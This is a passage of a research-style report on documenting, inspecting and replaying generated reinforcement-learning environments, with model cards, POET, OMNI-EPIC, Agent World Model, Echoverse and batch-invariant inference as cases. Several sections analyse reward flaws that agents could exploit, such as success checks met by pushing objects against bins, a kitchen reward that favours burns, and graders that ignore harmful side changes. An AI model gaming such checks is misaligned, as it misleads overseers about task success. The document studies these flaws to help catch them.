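Most of the evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed about two million models there and found that 67% had a model card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, although model cards are meant to be one or two pages long.

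Developers also tend to leave out the harder parts of model cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements, while more than 80% had nothing on how to interpret the model's decisions. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to extract standard facts from almost 98,000 entries for models that other people reuse, and the average entry supplied only 19.5% of the model-card information it looked for. Automated extraction may miss facts that appear in free text, but *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards manually and also found large gaps in required sections.

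Dataset cards are more complete. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) attributes this mainly to technical details such as structure and collection, and reports that the cards still cover privacy, legal questions and limitations poorly. If documentation for generated environments followed a similar pattern, an investigator would learn the file format of the episodes but not their known dangers. These figures are also weak evidence of upkeep, since a complete card may describe a version that its developer has since replaced.

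Large companies have more staff to write documentation, but they also have more to keep secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their public disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

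Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and a different set of companies, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* includes the same caution about the criteria. But some companies did withdraw information. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

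None of the index's 100 indicators is specifically about reinforcement learning environments. The closest indicators cover a company's five largest sources of synthetic data, the purpose of that data, and the objectives of each training stage. The robot company could satisfy the first of these by naming its world model, without mentioning the two updates.

Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection of Reward Reports to which volunteers can contribute. Of the four examples in their paper, one is invented, and people outside the development teams wrote the other three, largely from published material. None shows a developer documenting its own system as it changed, which is the purpose of the format.

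### When documentation becomes a formality

Developers may fill in such forms to look responsible without changing anything. Mehta and colleagues compare the forms to environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write since a 1970 law. The statements were supposed to improve decisions, but often served to justify projects. Mehta and colleagues see the same danger in the algorithm assessments that Canada and China require, and warn that Canada's could become a "bureaucratic rubber stamp".

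Better questions can help somewhat. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in one section. The researchers moved those questions into the relevant stages of the work and reworded others to discourage yes-or-no answers. A developer can still give a vague or misleading answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and also recommend outside audits.

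A company can also require a datasheet before anyone uses a dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a company's registry without one. It also recommends that the datasheet explain why decisions about the data were made, so that later users don't have to guess the reasons from a lineage graph. Such a rule would produce more datasheets, but it wouldn't give a hurried team a reason to write them well.

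The most convincing reply is to make the documents easy to contradict. Mehta and colleagues propose combining Reward Reports with standard performance tests and an organised way to collect users' complaints. Provenance records could make claims about training easier to contradict too. The robot team wrote that it expected unchanged scores after the March update, and anyone with access to the records could check whether the scores changed. An outside reader could then challenge the company, much as the public could comment on environmental impact statements and agencies had to respond to the comments. Responding takes staff, however, and one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

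Automation could reduce the work. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write the card, which conflicts with Gebru and colleagues' view that the writing itself should make people think. Some automation is unavoidable for a million generated worlds, because nobody can count that many ovens or copy that many hashes by hand. Automation is riskier for the reasons and expectations in the changelog, because if a language model made up a plausible reason for the March update, the entry would look complete even if nobody on the team had considered what the new world model might do to a hot oven.

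## Environments that exist as readable programs

The text a person reads in an environment program is also the text the computer runs, so it can't go out of date the way a changelog can. A changelog can give the wrong reason for a change or omit the change. If the household robot had trained in kitchens written as code, its investigators could look up how hot the oven was and how many points the robot lost for a burn. Some of these environments consist of a few numbers that configure a fixed simulator, and others are whole web applications that language models write and repair.

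### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate agent on each one. It describes every course with five parameters.

| Parameter | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
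| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The heights and widths are ranges from which the simulator draws the size of each obstacle, so POET also stores a seed with each course. Anyone with the simulator can rebuild the course exactly from the ranges and the seed, and even without it a reader can see that one course has wider gaps than another.

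A run begins with flat ground and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps:

1. *Mutation.* When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course, move some or all of the parameters up or down, and pick a new seed. It makes up to 512 such children at a time.
2. *Minimal criterion.* POET discards a child course if the score on it is below 50, which suggests that it is too hard for the current agents, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. It gives priority to the most novel of the rest, and removes the oldest courses when there are too many.
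3. *Training.* Each agent continues to practise on its own course.
4. *Transfer.* At intervals, POET tries every agent on the other courses, both as it is and after one more training step. If a visiting agent beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The reward is just as easy to read. At each time step the walker receives

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

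or −100 if it falls, which also ends the episode. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new agents walked up to a difficult obstacle and froze there until time ran out, because the reward formula takes away 100 points for a fall and none for standing still. POET's own agents trained with the same formula but did not freeze on these courses, because they had practised on easier ones first. Explaining the freezing therefore requires knowing both the reward formula and the order in which an agent met its environments.

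### The family tree in Enhanced POET

The five parameters limit POET to a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to the network, so in theory the ground can take any shape.

This network has no parameter called "gap width", and nobody could picture the terrain from its weights. But unlike a world model, it can generate the whole course before an agent enters it, given every position as input.

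Because its courses have no named parameters, Enhanced POET also needed a new way to measure novelty. It runs all its agents on a course and ranks them by score. The course counts as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground and first among tall stumps.

Enhanced POET keeps 40 courses active and moves older ones to an archive. Training stops on archived courses, but the novelty measure still includes them so that the algorithm doesn't keep rediscovering them. The researchers published a family tree of the first 100 courses from one run, with a picture of each course, a link to its parent, and its place in the order of creation. A reader can trace any of these courses back to flat ground and see where a new kind of obstacle first appeared.

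Agents can transfer between courses, however, so the history of a course does not include everywhere its current agent has trained. In the original POET, a resident agent had a 50% chance of being replaced by a transferred one. Enhanced POET lowered this to 22% by requiring the transferred agent to beat the highest of the resident's last five scores. The published tree marks the transfers from a single round, while a full run of 60,000 iterations has 2,400 rounds. An investigator would need the transfers from every round to trace where one agent had trained.

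### OMNI-EPIC and the model of interestingness

POET's worlds contain only terrain. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write whole environments in Python for a physics simulator. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads some similar tasks from an archive, including tasks that agents failed to learn, and proposes a new one in words.
2. A language model writes the environment program. It includes the objects, their movements, the reward, the conditions for ending an episode, and a separate function, `get_success`, that checks whether the agent completed the task.
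3. If the program doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A "model of interestingness", which is a language model with a different prompt, compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing worthwhile.
5. An agent trains on the task. If it fails the success check, the language model can simplify the world or change the reward for another attempt.
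6. The archive stores the task's description and code, marked as learned or failed.

The interestingness filter comes from *OMNI* (2023), which argues that "interesting" is too hard to define or measure directly, but that language models have learned a sense of it from human writing. The filter is the least readable step because the reason for a rejection lies in a model's judgement. A provenance record would need to include that model's version and its answer.

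The failed tasks in the archive can help explain why agents did not go on to practise a skill. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. One failed task was to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks that involved crossing platforms left out the pushing. The success and failure labels are only a rough guide, though, since 50 people who judged the agents' attempts agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time.

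In one of the published programs, the success check doesn't match the task description. According to its description, a robot must clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and placing each in the correct bin. In the code, an object counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it then touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. A robot could earn full points by pushing the planks against the bins.

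Faldor and colleagues expected `get_success` to be harder to exploit than the reward because agents don't train on it. But in this program, `get_success` reads the list of "placed" objects that the reward code fills in, so it repeats the reward code's mistake. The repair step didn't catch the mistake because the code ran. No agent trained on this program, which comes from a run that only simulated learning.

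### A kitchen program with a flaw

Suppose the household-robot company had asked a language model for kitchen programs instead of prompts for a world model. One of the programs might include these lines:

```python
def reset(self):
    self.oven_temp = 200.0        # degrees Celsius; oven just switched off
    self.burned = False
    self.delivered = False

def step(self, action):           # 24 steps per second
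    self.robot.move(action)
    self.oven_temp = max(20.0, self.oven_temp - 0.1)

    reward = -0.005               # discourage wasting time
    if self.gripper_in_oven() and self.oven_temp > 50 and not self.burned:
        reward -= 5.0             # discourage burns
        self.burned = True
    if self.tray_on_table() and not self.delivered:
        reward += 10.0            # reward the delivery
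        self.delivered = True
    return reward

def get_success(self):
    return self.delivered
```

Every comment describes a sensible rule, and the flaw appears only when a reader does the arithmetic. The oven needs 1,500 steps, or about a minute, to cool to 50 degrees. Waiting that long loses 7.5 points, while reaching in immediately loses 5. Training would therefore favour the burn, and `get_success` would accept it because the function checks only for the tray.

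The company could expose the problem before training by scripting one robot to wait and another to reach in, then comparing their totals. Ignoring the time both need to carry the tray, the robot that waits would get 2.5 points and the one that gets burned would get 5. But someone would only think of this test if they already suspected that the penalty for waiting might be too large.

Comparing versions requires less foresight. If an earlier version had deducted 0.001 points per step, the total penalty for waiting would have been only 1.5 points, and a standard text comparison would show the one changed line that made burns worthwhile. Comparing two versions of a world model the same way would show only that many weights had changed.

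### A thousand databases in Agent World Model

By 2026, language models could write much larger programs. For *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 imitation online services, such as shops and travel sites, where agents practise using software tools. GPT-5 generated 1,000 scenarios from the names of 100 popular websites, with ten tasks for each scenario. It then designed a database for each scenario, filled it with sample records, specified the tools, and wrote the code for the tools and the checks for each task. The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code.

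The pipeline and all 1,000 environments from Snowflake's *Agent World Model (AWM)* (2026) are public. In the commands that AWM lists, each stage writes its output to a separate file, so a reader who finds a faulty tool can check whether the mistake was already in the specification or the database design.

The pipeline runs each piece of generated code and returns any error message to GPT-5, which has up to five attempts to fix it. This catches code that crashes, but Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't look for code that runs and does the wrong thing. When they had two language models review 100 of the environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs, such as an empty field, but bugs also made 14.0% of the tasks impossible by GPT-5.1's count and 11.5% by Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

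To compute the reward, a program compares the database before and after the agent's work. A language model then reads the comparison together with the trajectory and chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. Both kinds of error earn zero points, so unless the developer stores the verdict, an investigator can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the environment was broken.

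Adding a judge makes the reward harder to read, but it improved the smallest model's score on a test of tool use. That model scored 64.5 after training with the judge, compared with 55.7 after training with the code check alone.

They also trained agents on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the services in text, an approach similar to Qwen-AgentWorld's. The agents trained in code scored higher overall on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. Readable environments can therefore train agents at least as well as a general-purpose simulator, although the researchers didn't test a model trained specifically to simulate. Their result also concerns databases, which are much easier to write as code than a realistic kitchen.

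Readable rules can help explain a habit that a model learns in training. As a side effect of training, the middle-sized model's score for avoiding hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect the rule that penalises badly formatted tool calls, because it always encourages the agent to use a tool and never to refuse. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the other two models trained with the same rule and their scores changed by less than half a point.

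### Repairing worlds in Echoverse

*Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research, focuses on fewer, more detailed environments. The researchers built ten imitation applications, including an online bank, a health-records system and a lodging site, and two collections of pages for practising date pickers and search filters. The agent operates them through the screen, as a person would.

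Language-model agents do most of the building and checking. They turn each application's specification into claims that software can test, then test each one by using the interface and inspecting the database. At least 95% of the claims must pass. Failures go into a readiness record, and any failure classed as a blocker holds the application back. A checking agent also reads the source code for each task to check whether the task is possible.

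Other agents group the failures by cause and repair them. They may change the application, a task's wording or its grading code, but they must not reduce what a task requires just to raise the pass rate. Otherwise, the easiest way to repair a task with a failed booking would be to remove the booking requirement.

Checking continues after training starts, because a defect in the environment can cause an attempt to fail. On the lodging site, agents couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests. Repairing it let them complete 78% of the bookings that depended on it, up from 48%. In the chat application, the grading code no longer matched the data, and a repair raised the share of tasks the code could grade from 34% to 99%.

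Reading the code might not have revealed the guest problem. Pandya and colleagues point out that a human tester can easily set the number of guests, while an agent that struggles with the control leaves the default value in place. Finding flaws that affect only a particular kind of user requires trajectories.

The team saves a new version of the environment after each round of repairs. A model trained on the first version of the lodging site completed 16.2% of its tasks, and one trained on the second completed 38.5%. The tasks also changed, and the team tested each model on the version it was trained on, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the repairs. But because results can differ this much between versions, a record has to include the version as well as the name of the site.

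Readers can also spot a gap in the published grading rule. The grader checks for the required change in the database and allows any others, so that an agent can star an email while marking it as read. As described, the rule makes no exception for harmful changes, so an agent that made the right booking but also deleted a saved address could receive full marks.

### Who reads a million programs?

Generating each environment for *Agent World Model* cost about 57 cents. A person reading one line every five seconds would need almost three hours to read the code for one environment, and more than a year of full-time work to read the code for all 1,000. Reading a million kitchen environments with programs of the same length would take about 1,500 working years.

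Language models can read programs much faster than people can, but the two reviewers in *Agent World Model* reported different numbers of bugs, 4.1 and 2.7 per environment. Careful checks before training can also miss flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes that developers made during training to environments they had already audited. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found ways to cheat in 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks.

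An environment's code shows only what could happen in it. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained their agents on 526 of the 1,000 environments in the public collection, so almost half of the collection describes services the agents never used. Similarly, the kitchen program contains a hot oven but doesn't show whether the robot opened it in three episodes or 3,000. Investigators need a record of the robot's actions to find out.

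Some of an environment's content may not be in its code. Echoverse's discussion forum, for example, has a database of 2.55 million comments, and any comment could influence an agent that reads it. Outsiders also need access to inspect an environment, and Microsoft released four of the twelve Echoverse worlds, with tasks for evaluation but not for training.

These are strong objections to the idea that people will review generated code before an agent trains on it, but they are weaker once something has gone wrong. After the first burn, the robot company could search a million programs for ovens in minutes and run the patient and impatient robots in every kitchen it found, without having to read the other programs.

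A world model doesn't allow that kind of search. *AgentGarten* (2026) argues that keeping a world's state and rules inside a network prevents direct inspection, editing and testing. The claim about testing is slightly too strong, because the company could generate thousands of hot ovens and count how often the gripper comes out unharmed. But the count would describe only those ovens, while the line `reward -= 5.0` applies to the first burn in every episode of that program.

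### Code for the state, a network for the picture

Some developers combine the two approaches, with code to keep track of the world and a neural network to make it look real. Google DeepMind may follow, since its Genie 4 announcement names such hybrids as a future direction, according to *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026). In *AgentGarten*, leaving out the position of the camera, the two parts are

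s<sub>t+1</sub> = f<sub>p</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

x<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>0…t−1</sub>, c<sub>0…t</sub>, y)

The program p computes the next state s from the current state and the agent's action a. The network R then draws the picture x from the earlier pictures, a text description y, and the program's rough image c of the scene's shapes.

The first formula doesn't contain x, so a drawing error can't alter the state directly. If the oven disappears from the picture, the program still stores the oven's position and temperature. Developers can also save the sequence of states and redraw it in a different style.

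The agent sees only the picture, however, and the image c contains only depth or surface directions, not temperature. Colours come from the text, a reference picture and the earlier frames. A program could therefore record an oven as being at 200 degrees while the network drew it looking cold. Investigators could count every time the gripper entered a hot oven, but they would need the pictures to learn whether the robot could have seen that the oven was hot.

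Other hybrids divide the work less clearly. In *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026), coding agents receive the finished video and attach its appearance to the part of the world it shows, so the stored world includes generated pictures as well as code. In *Code World Model*, Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) let a coding agent revise the rules while the world is running, so a record would need each version of the code and the step at which it took effect.

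Chen and colleagues' program sets positions and overall movements, and the video model fills in small motions and physical contact from what it has learned. Their evidence so far is a prototype whose videos match simple programmed worlds reasonably well when judged by eye. If the household robot trained in such a world, the program could record its gripper inside a 200-degree oven while the video showed the gripper coming out unharmed.

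## Regenerating an episode from its recipe

If the household-robot company kept recipes but no videos, its investigators would have to regenerate the oven episodes before they could watch them. The same recipe can produce a different video on another type of chip, or on the same chip under a heavier load, even though in principle the recipe determines every frame. The investigators would therefore have to decide how closely the regenerated videos must match the originals.

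### Three standards of replay

In the table, x is the original episode and x′ is the regenerated one.

| Standard | Condition | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical | x′ = x, in every bit of every frame | Is this the video the robot trained on? Does the judge still give it 88 points? |
| Perceptually close | d(x′, x) ≤ ε, where d measures visual difference and ε is a chosen limit | Did the oven in this episode glow? Did the gripper come out unharmed? |
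| Statistically alike | Over many replays, events are about as frequent as in the originals | How often did the world model draw hot ovens without a glow after the second update? |

A hash is enough to check a bit-identical replay, so the company could delete a video and still verify its replacement. The hash is useless for the looser standards, because changing even one pixel produces an unrelated hash. Checking that a replay is perceptually close requires keeping at least part of the original, such as one small frame per second.

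Two common measures of visual difference are SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares the structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents them and equals 0 if they are identical. Both average over the whole picture, so a replay could score well and still lack a small detail the investigators were looking for, such as a glowing oven door.

Statistically alike replays can't show what happened in a particular episode, but they are good for comparing versions of a world model. If an event occurs in a share p of n replays, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 replays and an event in 20% of them, that is 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a world model that usually draws the glow from one that usually doesn't. Rare events are harder to measure, because if the gripper burned in one episode out of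 10,000, 400 replays would have a 96% chance of containing no burn at all. Random sampling easily misses rare but important outcomes, which Seo and colleagues give as a reason for steering the noise towards an event.

### Minimal traces in ordinary simulators

Exact replay is easiest in a conventional simulator. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss propose in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that researchers publish a *minimal trace* of each training run, consisting of the environment's starting configuration and the agent's actions. For CartPole, a classic task in which a cart balances a pole, the configuration is a list of ten values, such as gravity, the length of the pole and the random seed. In a deterministic simulator, the same configuration and actions always lead to the same observations and rewards, so researchers don't need to store them. The kitchen program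 with the cooling oven would replay this way.

The researchers trained agents for a million steps in each of 11 environments, saved both full and minimal traces, and regenerated the full traces from the minimal ones. For the Atari game Pong, the minimal trace took up 8 MB instead of 94 GB, and regenerating the full trace took 6% of the original training time. The storage saved depends on how much larger the observations are than the actions. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot observes 24 numbers and chooses 4 at each step, the minimal trace was still about a third the size of the full one.

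The regenerated trace for BipedalWalker varied in size, which should have been impossible. The researchers found that 5 out of 100 replays differed from the original because of rounding errors. The other environments had no failures. A few replays may therefore not be enough to reveal that a physics simulator is nondeterministic.

With minimal traces, a reviewer can check a published reward curve without the original computing cluster, or calculate a median where the paper gave only an average. The racing game TrackMania already uses replays to check leaderboard entries. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a trace can't show what produced the actions, which could have come from a person or a hand-written rule. A successful replay of the robot's episode would confirm what those gripper movements led to, but not that checkpoint 3,110 produced them.

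### Why the order of addition matters

A world model is harder to replay than Pong because it depends on enormous numbers of additions with rounded results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, which rounds to 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

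The exact answer is 1,008, and neither order produces it. Computers keep more digits than in this example, but neural networks often use short number formats to save time and memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the problem with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, adding them in that order gives about 0.2002, while adding 0.2 before −0.1 gives about 0.2012.

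The order varies because a graphics processor, or GPU, divides long sums among many cores. When a language model produces text, it normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result every time. The paper gives a better explanation for changing results than the popular one, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

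The *batch size*, the number of requests the GPU processes together, does vary. Each operation runs as a small program called a kernel. With a large batch, the kernel can give every core whole sums to calculate, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial results. Four numbers that one core would add as ((a + b) + c) + d might become (a + b) + (c + d). A user who sends the same request twice can therefore get different answers, depending on how many other people's requests are processed with it. The robot company would run into this problem if it generated its kitchens in batches of 32 and an investigator regenerated one alone.

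Changing the GPU can alter the arithmetic even at the same batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), software libraries choose different kernels for different chips. The circuits that multiply matrices also round intermediate results differently across generations of Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia doesn't officially document how they round.

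### From rounding errors to different pictures

Most of these differences are tiny, but they can grow into visible ones. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image models. They fixed the prompt and seed, and generated each image both alone and in a batch. Repeating exactly the same run always gave a bit-identical image, so chance can't explain any differences. Batching changed nearly every image. The table gives the average SSIM for the study's four diffusion models.

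| Model and number format | In a batch compared with alone | On two types of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, fp16 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, bf16 | about 0.90 | 0.970 |
| HiDream-O1, bf16 | 1 (bit-identical) | 0.913 |
| FLUX 3 Klein, bf16 | 0.999 | 0.699 |

The two columns come partly from experiments with different set-ups, so small gaps between them mean little. But FLUX 3 Klein, which batching barely affected, still produced clearly different pictures on a second type of GPU. A developer who has tested replay only on the original machines can't assume it will work on others.

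Most of the changed images were as good as the originals. The exceptions included pictures with digits. For example, Qwen-Image-2.1 drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone, but with wrong or corrupted digits when it generated the image in a batch. The number on an oven's temperature display in a generated kitchen could change in the same way.

The other two models in the study are autoregressive, meaning that they build a picture from a sequence of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones. Their average SSIM under batching was only about 0.4 to 0.6 in the tests with 100 prompts. Conde and colleagues hypothesize that one changed token alters the context for all the later ones, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step and can smooth out small errors. If they are right, many video world models share the autoregressive models' weakness even though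 they use diffusion. They generate a short stretch of video by diffusion and then use it as the history for the next stretch, so any error left in the first becomes part of the input to the second.

Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Action Forcing*, measured how such errors grow. Their world model continues videos filmed by small rovers driving through cities. It generates six seconds in eight chunks of 12 frames, with a fixed seed for each chunk. They ran the same weights and seeds on different GPUs and compared the average pixel value of each frame. The average difference was 0.43 in the first chunk and 13.08 by the eighth, about 30 times as large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as they usually do, the final difference was about 5% of the range. This measure may understate the change, since two frames can be equally bright and show different streets. A two-minute episode of the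 household robot would have 160 chunks of this length.

The researchers also compared two summary statistics for scenes in which the model had an instruction to keep the camera still:

- *Movement* measures how far the camera's motion departs from that in the real video. The scores for individual scenes had a correlation of 0.995 between the two runs, and none changed by more than 2.2. For comparison, the averages of the models in the study ranged from 1.8 to 45.9.
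- *Animation* divides the picture into 64 cells and counts those with motion of their own, for example from a passing pedestrian. The correlation was only 0.50. One scene fell from 19 moving cells to 1, and another from 9 to none.

A plausible reason is that the instruction largely determines the camera's motion but leaves the pedestrians to the world model. If so, replaying the robot episode on new hardware might preserve the gripper's general path but lose the steam above a dish. The evidence is limited to one rerun, and Sundar and colleagues did not measure whether their other statistics, such as the rate of distorted geometry, were stable. They recommend using the same hardware for any rerun of the still-camera tests.

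Differences in the picture also make the recorded actions less meaningful. The robot chose each gripper movement in response to the original frames. If the replay places the oven ten centimetres further left, the gripper might hit the door and never reach the tray. The investigators could let the robot choose new actions, but that would produce a new episode.

### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

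Thinking Machines Lab's solution is *batch-invariant* inference, in which every kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A language model needs new kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. The simplest method keeps each sum on one core, even if other cores are idle. A kernel can also split long sums into pieces of a fixed size. For attention, SGLang, a program for running language models, always divides a text of 6,000 tokens into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904. It does not cut a piece in two to fill the remaining space in a batch.

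*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the same request 1,000 times, the new kernels gave bit-identical outputs every time. They also made the model about 61.5% slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an improved version with an average slowdown of 34.35%. One of its tests took prompts of different lengths from the same long text and put them in random batches. Over 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for prompts of the same length, while its deterministic mode produced only one for each length.

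An agent in training usually has to choose its actions partly at random, so regenerating an episode requires the same random numbers as well as identical calculations. SGLang's deterministic mode calculates the random numbers from a seed that the user supplies with each request, so the same input and seed lead to the same choice.

LMSYS also worked with the developers of slime, a program for reinforcement learning, to make the training itself repeatable. This required deterministic versions of the calculations that update the weights, and fixed settings for communication between GPUs. Two separate training runs of an 8-billion-parameter language model then produced identical curves. With this system, the robot's investigators could repeat one update with and without an oven episode, and know that any difference in the weights came from the episode. Sundar and colleagues' training run, by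 contrast, stopped being bit-reproducible after the first step, because its update calculations used nondeterministic kernels.

Developers have their own reason to adopt these methods, which can help remove small mismatches between the software that runs the agent and the software that trains it. However, the slowdown is still a deterrent, and LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, the mode also didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and models split across more than two GPUs needed further changes.

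By November 2026, vLLM, another widely used inference engine, offered batch invariance too, and researchers had proposed alternatives with less overhead. LLM-42, for example, generates text at normal speed, checks the result with a reproducible calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. Its overhead grows with the share of requests that need to be reproducible, so a company that wants every training episode to be replayable would benefit less from it than one that needs this only for occasional tests.

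### Does batch invariance work for video?

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes from work on language models that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem. That is probably true of video models too, but nobody has solved the problem for them yet. Conde and colleagues call batch-invariant execution an open problem even for still images.

The researchers tried to correct individual operations. In SDXL, a batched image first differed from one generated alone at a convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring parts of a picture and is not among the three that Thinking Machines Lab replaced. In the 8-bit version of Qwen-Image-2.1, the first difference came from a scaling factor that all the images in a batch share. Correcting these did not make either model batch-invariant as a whole. The researchers had more success with Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that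 works much like a language model. Correcting its normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention together eliminated all 576 token mismatches in one test image. World models that produce tokens may therefore be the first to benefit from such corrections.

Until then, a developer can generate each episode on its own, though this wastes much of the GPU's capacity and would be expensive for a million episodes. For all six image models, repeating a single-image run on the same GPU gave a bit-identical result. Repeating a whole batch also worked, so the developer could instead record the batch size and regenerate an episode in a batch of the same size. In a small test of Janus-Pro, changing the content of the other seven prompts didn't affect the result when their padded length stayed the same. It might in other models, especially those with a shared scaling factor.

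None of these methods makes a replay portable. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a repeatable calculation may give a different result on a different GPU or software version. Anyone who verifies a claim about training by repeating the computation must therefore allow some tolerance.

### Missing models and changing web pages

Some replays fail because an input no longer exists. Once a provider retires a rented world model, nobody can regenerate its episodes, even from a complete recipe. If the provider has reused the old model's name for a new one, the replay will still run, but it will produce a convincing kitchen that differs from the one in the original episode.

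Software updates can have a similar effect on a company that owns its world model. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues recommend publishing code in a container, a package that includes the libraries a program needs. But a container normally relies on the host computer's GPU driver, so updating the driver can change which kernels run even if the container's files don't change.

A replay can be misleading if it leaves out a caption from a helper model. If the caption "the phone rings" appeared after 40 seconds and the robot hurried from then on, a replay without it would show a calm kitchen and a robot hurrying for no apparent reason.

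Live web pages are the hardest environments to replay. An agent that trained with a real search engine, as in the Qwen Team's comparison run, saw results that may have changed by the next day, so the query and the address are not enough to recover them. The company has to save each response when it arrives, which amounts to keeping an experience log for that part of the episode.

The point where a replay departs from the original can help identify the cause. Rounding errors usually start small and grow, as they did in Sundar and colleagues' chunks. The wrong weights or prompt would probably change the first generated frames, and a missing caption would have no effect until the step where it belonged. An error in the units of the actions might appear only at the second movement, as in the navigation code that Apon and colleagues audited. Investigators need some original frames from throughout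 the episode to make these comparisons.

### Keeping replay possible for five years

If the robot company wants to replay an episode in 2031, it has to keep more than the recipe.

| What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| The weights of all three versions of the world model, including the part that produces pixels | A hash can identify a file but can't restore it |
| The random number generator's code, or the starting noise itself | Another generator can turn the same seed into different noise |
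| Batch size, number format and kernel settings for each run | Each can change the picture |
| The container, the GPU driver and their installation files | Download sites may remove old versions |
| Captions from helper models and responses from the web | Their sources may change or disappear |
| Several working computers with the original type of GPU | Other chips may round differently |
| Complete videos of a random sample of episodes | The company needs originals to test replays against |

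The computers are the hardest item to keep, because hardware breaks and manufacturers stop selling old models. The company should replay its sample regularly, and always before it updates a driver or disposes of a machine. If a test fails while the old system still works, the company has time to regenerate the important episodes and store them as video, whereas a failure that nobody discovers until 2031 may be impossible to repair.

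Saving some frames along the way would make replay on new hardware more reliable. The first chunk in Sundar and colleagues' experiment was almost the same on both machines, and their model needs only one chunk of history to continue a video. Saving every fourth chunk would let a replay restart from original frames every three seconds, before the errors had grown very large. It would also mean storing a quarter of the video, so keeping recipes would save less storage. A model with a longer memory would need more history at each restart, and for Genie 3, whose memory spans about a minute, the company might as well keep the whole episode.

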